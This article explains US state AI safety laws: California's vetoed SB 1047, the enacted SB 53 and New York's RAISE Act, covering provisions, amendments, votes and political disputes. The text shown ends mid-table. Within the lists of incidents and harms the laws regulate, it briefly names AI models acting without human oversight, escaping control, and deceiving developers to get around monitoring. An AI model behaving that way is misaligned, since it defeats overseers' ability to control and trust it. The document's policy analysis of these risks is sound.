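# Democratic state legislators and AI safety law: Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and California politics

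## SB 1047: the first California AI safety bill, 2023 to August 2024

As state legislators, Democrats Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York wrote the first US state bills aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems. Wiener introduced the first of these, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in February 2024. It would have required the companies building those systems to write safety plans, test their models and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law.

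The bill dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training such a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic operations this takes can be counted. More operations have generally meant a more capable model, so legislators can use the count as a rough measure of capability, though better methods can achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Developers can estimate the count before training starts. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 2024 hearing, described the bill's targets as models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

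### Wiener and the origins of the bill

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had taken on large technology companies before. Net neutrality was one of his first causes in the state Senate, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. After the first Trump administration rolled back the federal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, he got a California version passed into law despite opposition from the telecom and cable companies. He turned to AI in 2023, after meeting San Franciscans who feared that models might soon conduct cyberattacks, create biological weapons, or "go rogue" and crash financial markets or seize control of infrastructure. He published an outline of a bill that September and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

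Congress was the more obvious place to pass such a law, but it had not done so. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, conceded that these risks involve national security and that federal law might in theory suit them better. But it doubted that Congress would act in time. A California law would also have unusual reach, because most of the leading AI companies were based there.

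In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The opponents at that stage were mostly trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

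A California bill starts in its author's house, which for SB 1047 was the 40-seat Senate. Committees on the subject hear it first. An appropriations committee then reviews its cost, and can hold an expensive bill on a "suspense file" before deciding whether it advances. After a floor vote, the bill goes through the same steps in the other house, the 80-seat Assembly. If members there change the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes. The final, "enrolled" text then goes to the governor to sign or veto. Authors and committees can rewrite a bill at almost every stage. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between introduction and enrolment.

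### What the enrolled bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but not the dollar threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the dollar threshold would increasingly have determined which models the bill covered.

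Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, had a separate threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. Below that threshold, supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible. But the clause on smaller fine-tunes was untidily drafted. It repeated the $10 million minimum, so, read literally, fine-tunes that cost less than that fell into neither category.

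The duties all turned on "critical harm", which a model had to cause or "materially enable" in one of four ways:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
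- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Legislators left "mass casualties" undefined, but they excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This answered the complaint that a developer might be liable for repeating information from a textbook.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting training and every copy under its own control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to companies that release their weights openly. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol" setting out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether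 the company had followed it. It had to publish a redacted copy, show the full one to the state Attorney General on request, and review the protocol every year.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer made this judgement itself, without advance approval from any agency, and the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

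To let outsiders test that judgement, the bill required a third-party audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public. It also required a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies could not stop or punish employees who took evidence of violations or of unreasonable risk to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risks, and warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

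Operators of very large computing clusters also had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work. These were clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

The Attorney General could seek civil penalties for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, far less than the $500 million of damage that counted as critical harm. The more serious threats were damages, including punitive damages,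 and court orders, which the Attorney General could seek before any harm occurred.

California law already made people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have given courts a written safety plan to judge a developer by. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models.

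The bill's closing provisions created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve audit rules, non-binding safety guidance and updates to the computing thresholds. They also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, for researchers and others who could not afford their own. The CalCompute provisions depended on funding from the legislature. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also includes these closing provisions.

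### From the early versions to "reasonable care"

Six weeks after its introduction, the bill worked quite differently. Under the 20 March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties, but had to certify the finding under penalty of perjury, so in effect executives would be swearing to the limits of a model they had not yet built. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certificates and issued safety standards. Developers and cluster operators also had to publish uniform price lists, which had no evident connection to preventing catastrophes.

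By June the bill had its $100 million minimum, and the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe in advance. The largest changes came in August.

| | 20 March 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
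| Main test | Can the developer reasonably exclude a hazardous capability? | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |
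| Basis of the 10 and 30 percent penalties | Development cost, excluding labour | Development cost, excluding labour | Cost of training computation |

Anthropic strongly influenced the August changes. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and listed the amendments that would win its support. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and it liked the safety plans, which resembled a policy it had already adopted. But it objected to the state enforcing detailed standards before any harm had occurred. The company argued that AI safety was too new a field for that. It had spent months drafting its own policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. It added that a state agency with no experience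 of building frontier models might require the wrong things.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could choose what it contained. If a catastrophe followed and a deficient plan had materially contributed, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic argued that courts rightly don't hold a laptop's maker liable when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can't prevent it, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse.

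Under this scheme, Anthropic wrote, companies that doubted the danger could ignore it "at their own peril". Anthropic counted this as an advantage, but it is also the scheme's weak point, because most of the peril in a mass-casualty event falls on other people, and the developers who most need deterring are the ones who think the event will never happen.

Wiener and the committee accepted many of Anthropic's requests. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the pricing rules from the bill, limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and made the quality of a safety plan a factor in liability. They also replaced "reasonable assurance", which seemed to require a developer to vouch for a result, with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which requires it to behave as a prudent developer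 would. Anthropic did not get 15 days to report incidents, an end to the checks on cluster customers, narrower whistleblower rules or the removal of the catch-all category of critical harm, all of which it had requested.

Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the resulting bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It stopped short of an endorsement, saying that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It still worried about court orders before any harm and about how the state would shape the audits. Anthropic was harsher a year later, when it backed SB 53 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

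In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, counted some of the August amendments as clear improvements and others as concessions that somewhat weakened its protection. That seems a fair reading. The amendments removed the state's standard-setting office and dropped the auditor's certificate as a condition of release, but they would have required developers' first audits two years sooner. Several Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill.

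### The votes

SB 1047 met almost no opposition in the Senate. Nobody voted against it in three committees, and the full chamber passed it 32–1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows committee votes of 8–0 in June, 9–1 in early July and 11–3 on 15 August, when the Appropriations Committee sent the amended bill to the floor.

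The Assembly passed SB 1047 48–16 on 28 August. Forty-six Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted in favour, and nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against, based on matching the names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) to parties. The Democratic opponents were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Another nine Democrats did not vote, two because of illness. A bill needs 41 votes however many members take part, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting no. About a quarter of the Assembly's Democrats did one or the other.

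The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30–9. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the result as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and called the vote bipartisan. The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September.

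## The Democratic dispute over SB 1047 and Newsom's veto, August to September 2024

Wiener's most prominent political opponents were California Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August 2024 to ask that the legislature set the bill aside for further study. She said she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointing out that he had published an outline almost a year earlier and that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

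On 15 August Lofgren and seven colleagues urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill the same day, so their letter addressed the earlier version. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

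Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly. They had now seen the amendments and called them great improvements. They also supported the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute research cluster, but they still asked the legislature to reject the bill.

### Immature tests and hypothetical harms

Lofgren's first objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that no standard test could confirm that a model was able to cause a critical harm, yet the bill required companies to follow guidance that industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Wiener replied that NIST had just issued a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had already promised to do this kind of testing, both to the White House and at an international meeting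 in Seoul.

Lofgren was wrong about the guidance provision in the enrolled bill, which would have required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and NIST's advice. Her description fits an older clause that would have made developers implement such guidance. The California State Assembly's June analysis shows that clause among the deleted text.

Lofgren's objection about the tests was stronger. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary mostly critical of the bill's opponents, agreed that it is hard to find out everything a frontier model can do and that good practice was still developing. But the bill required reasonable care, so a court would have asked what a prudent developer could do with the tests then available. Weak tests would have made the law less protective and left developers less sure whether they were complying, but developers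 could still have obeyed it. Wiener argued that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never act. Lofgren had not asked for complete clarity, though neither of her letters described what evidence would be enough.

The second complaint was that Wiener had chosen the wrong harms. Lofgren listed misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs as existing problems, and wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, made a similar argument in a statement on 13 August. He agreed that AI needed legislation, but thought this bill would be ineffective and punish small businesses. According to the text reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he proposed starting with clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy law and antitrust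 rules.

Wiener answered that the California legislature, unlike Congress, usually deals with one problem per bill. He listed nine other AI bills then before it, on subjects such as deepfake pornography, deceptive election material and automated decisions. Newsom later signed 17 AI-related bills from that session, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Legislators were addressing present harms through other bills, though SB 1047 did not. Khanna's three proposals were worth considering, but none would have led a company to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

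No AI model had caused a catastrophe, so supporters of a law meant to prevent the first one had no earlier example to cite. To argue that the harms were more than "hypothetical," Wiener relied on expert warnings. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models.

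Lofgren and Eshoo made a better argument in their letter to Rivas. They proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons, because a modified model released in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway. Such controls would be useful with or without SB 1047, but they would not address cyberattacks, which were also among the bill's critical harms.

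### Open models

Some companies, including Meta with its Llama models, release models openly by publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many startups and academics built on Llama. Critics thought SB 1047 would end open releases by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and by making them liable for what other people did with it.

Lofgren wrote that developers would have to add "kill switches" that could turn off a system at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a system. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported an objection from the AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and users, that developers lose control of a model once others download it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism CalChamber (2024) publicised, warned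 that the restrictions on open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

Wiener told Lofgren that she had misread the clause, because it covered only models in the developer's possession. The enrolled text supports him, since it limits the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer". But when he wrote to her, the bill was slightly less clear than he claimed. The June version covered copies and modified versions only if they were under the developer's control, but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Brookings thought this could have caused real confusion, and the August amendments added the missing words. Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the complaint in their letter to Rivas.

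The shutdown clause would have made little difference to entrepreneurs using models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company could already cut them off. The clause also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The worry about liability was better founded. Both the duty of reasonable care and the ban on release took account of what modified copies of a model might do. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was careless in itself. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Roll Call that this was like holding the producer of a raw material responsible for whatever people made from it.

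The bill limited this exposure by passing responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough, and by covering only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, favourable to the bill, suggested that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have done the same damage without the model. Developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law.

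SB 1047 would have restricted the open release of very large models that turned out to be dangerous, which was part of its purpose. It might also have led a cautious company to hold back a model that a court would have allowed. Lofgren predicted a much broader effect, that developers would stop releasing open models. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. But that advice concerned models whose weights were already widely available, and Wiener's bill was aimed at models larger than any then known.

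### Companies leaving, and leaving it to Congress

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. OpenAI also suggested that companies would leave. Wiener called this a "tired argument", as Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill applied to companies that did business in California, wherever their offices were. He added that people had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law.

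That is a good answer on relocation, because the enrolled bill defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention where. It is a weaker answer to Lofgren's other prediction, since a company could escape the law by not serving Californians. Her example was Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on behalf of the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi thought that no sensible business would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid a fairly small compliance cost. Neither side could prove its forecast, but Lofgren's case depended on compliance being expensive, and she offered no estimate of the cost.

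Her last objection would have applied to almost any state bill on the subject. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had often defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal pre-emption, but that here the state should defer to Congress. They argued that AI had national and international reach, and that a badly designed law could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

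Wiener replied that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law at any time. The bill also contained a clause giving way to federal law, so it would not have obstructed a national law if Lofgren had got one passed. In August 2024 the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule at all, although there is a respectable case for a single national rule. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the bill's congressional opponents after the veto to pursue federal versions of the provisions they had supported.

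Pelosi thought in 2024 that Wiener should leave technology to Congress, but in 2018 she had appeared beside him in San Francisco to support his net neutrality bill, according to her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018). Politico reported a suggestion that she opposed SB 1047 for a personal reason, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for her seat in Congress. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024), Pelosi said of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about," and insisted that her position had nothing to do with elections. No public evidence established such a motive, and members of Congress with no family interest in the seat had made much the same criticisms before her.

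### Lobbying and polls

Most of the large technology companies opposed the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters that barely mentioned the whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI so that companies would not face a patchwork of state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would discourage investment and weaken the country's technological lead. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, published a joint letter from groups "across the ideological spectrum" that complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, wanted more work done on the bill.

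Some of the campaign against SB 1047 was misleading. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their software. As Brookings explained, a developer could have been convicted of perjury only for knowingly making a false statement, and legislators removed the perjury clause anyway.

AI researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, supported the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told state leaders that it was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill would make AI less safe, because researchers would have fewer open models to check for problems. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably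 pass the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and some Hollywood figures also asked Newsom to sign it.

Gandhi cited a poll, commissioned by a sponsor of the bill, in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. The question was about requiring companies to test their models for safety risks. A rival poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, but the pollsters first told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars. Small startups were not training $100 million models, so the pollsters misdescribed the bill. The first poll shows that voters liked the idea of safety testing, but it did not measure opinion on audits, shutdown duties and liability, and few voters can have had an opinion on those.

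### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024), he gave two main reasons, both about which models the bill covered. He did not mention open models, liability or companies moving away, although he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

One of Newsom's objections was that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection has some merit. No agency could lower the bill's $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. The obvious remedy was to cover more developers, but Newsom also worried about holding back innovation.

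He also presented the thresholds as an alternative to judging a system's "actual risks", but the bill used both. Developers whose models met the size thresholds had to investigate the risks, and whether they could release a model depended on the risk they found.

Newsom's other reason was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Ng and the groups behind the NetChoice letter had also wanted the law to focus on how models were used.

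A law based on uses suits harms such as discrimination, where a model that screens job applicants deserves more scrutiny than one that corrects spelling. It is much less suited to the harms in SB 1047. A general-purpose model that corrects spelling for most of its users may also be able to help one of them attack a power grid, and the developer can't tell this from the purpose it sells the model for. Newsom did not explain how a law based on uses would deal with that case.

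Wiener fairly complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In the statement from his office, he also said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom generally did not comment on pending legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

Newsom asked for a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems but did not identify which of the bill's duties lacked evidence. Yet he accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable penalties. He rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks from AI. He added that a California-only approach "may well be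 warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

Newsom disagreed with Lofgren on that point. She praised the veto the same day and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Redrafting the bill could address Newsom's objection but not hers, and he turned to a group of AI experts for advice on what a state law should contain.

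## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: the laws that passed, 2025 to 2026

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a small bill about whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. In June, Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. On 8 July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

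### From the expert report to SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, but the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, quotes a warning from an international report led by Yoshua Bengio that rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to act.

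Disclosure rules partly solve this problem, because a state can make a company publish its test results without first settling how dangerous its models are. Legislators can then use the results to decide whether they need a stricter law. The working group favoured more transparency, along with whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener's July amendments followed that approach and would require companies to explain how they dealt with catastrophic risk, without dictating their methods.

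The committee added more of the group's recommendations on 16 July. Developers would have to say which capabilities would make a model dangerous, and disclose when a model reached them. From 2030 they would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The committee chose that date to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators deleted the audits before the final vote. They also weakened the bill in other ways. The committee had exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and the final law raised that threshold to $500 million for most duties. The July text would have made companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but the final law lets them send confidential summaries to the state instead. The theft of a model's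 weights no longer counts as a reportable incident unless someone is hurt. Legislators broadened the law in one respect, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people threatened to more than 50.

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same figure but also set a minimum training cost, which SB 53 does not. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers.

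The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

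A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan describes how the company decides whether a model may be dangerous, reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased weights. The company must follow the plan and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

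Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any.

A model can also cause harm before its release, so large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

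All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
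- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The agency keeps these reports confidential, but from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year.

Developers may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain managers. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

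The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety plan. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fining companies for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to promise little. Requiring them to publish the plans partly offsets this, since critics and competitors can see when a plan is vague.

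### What SB 53 gave up, and who voted for it

In SB 53, Wiener gave up SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty, yearly audits, checks on the customers of computing clusters and new state board. SB 53 also sets no new standard of care for developers, so courts would apply ordinary liability law after a disaster. A company that found a catastrophic risk in its model could still release the model without breaking SB 53, if it was honest about the risk and its own safety plan allowed the release.

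That made the bill easier to support. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed this one. The July analysis lists Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, and Common Sense Media among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

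The Senate passed the original small bill 37–0 in May. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it. The Assembly passed the expanded version 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Matching the Assembly names to parties shows that 55 Democrats and four Republicans (Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez) voted in favour. Only five Assembly Democrats voted no or did not vote, compared with 16 on SB 1047. Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, who had opposed the earlier bill, voted for this one.

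In his signing message, quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Newsom asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any future federal standards while keeping its "high bar".

### The RAISE Act in New York

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, won his seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He had trained in computer science and worked as a data scientist at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with state Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat. Gounardes (2025) compared using powerful AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt.

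The RAISE Act originally required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In June 2025, the Senate approved the bill 58–1 and the Assembly approved it 119–22 (Longterm Wiki, *S6953B / A6453B*).

Even without audits, the June text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Those developers could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. They had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General and the homeland security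 division. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to order a company to comply. The law would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the bill on 19 December, only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The text Hochul signed therefore still had the June thresholds, and the agreed version needed a second bill, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained. That bill appeared on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright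 Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the June text and replaced it with text taken largely from SB 53. Hochul and the legislature dropped the release ban, replaced the spending threshold with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. They also adopted SB 53's narrower list of incidents. The June list had included the theft of weights and the critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt, if these clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

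Bores and Gounardes did keep or gain some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers still have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the law. Large developers must pay for the office and register with it, naming their major owners if they are privately held. The office can also make further rules about reporting and publication. This power could matter more than the higher fines, because New York can ask for more information as models change without passing another law.

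### The three laws compared

The RAISE column below describes the law as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
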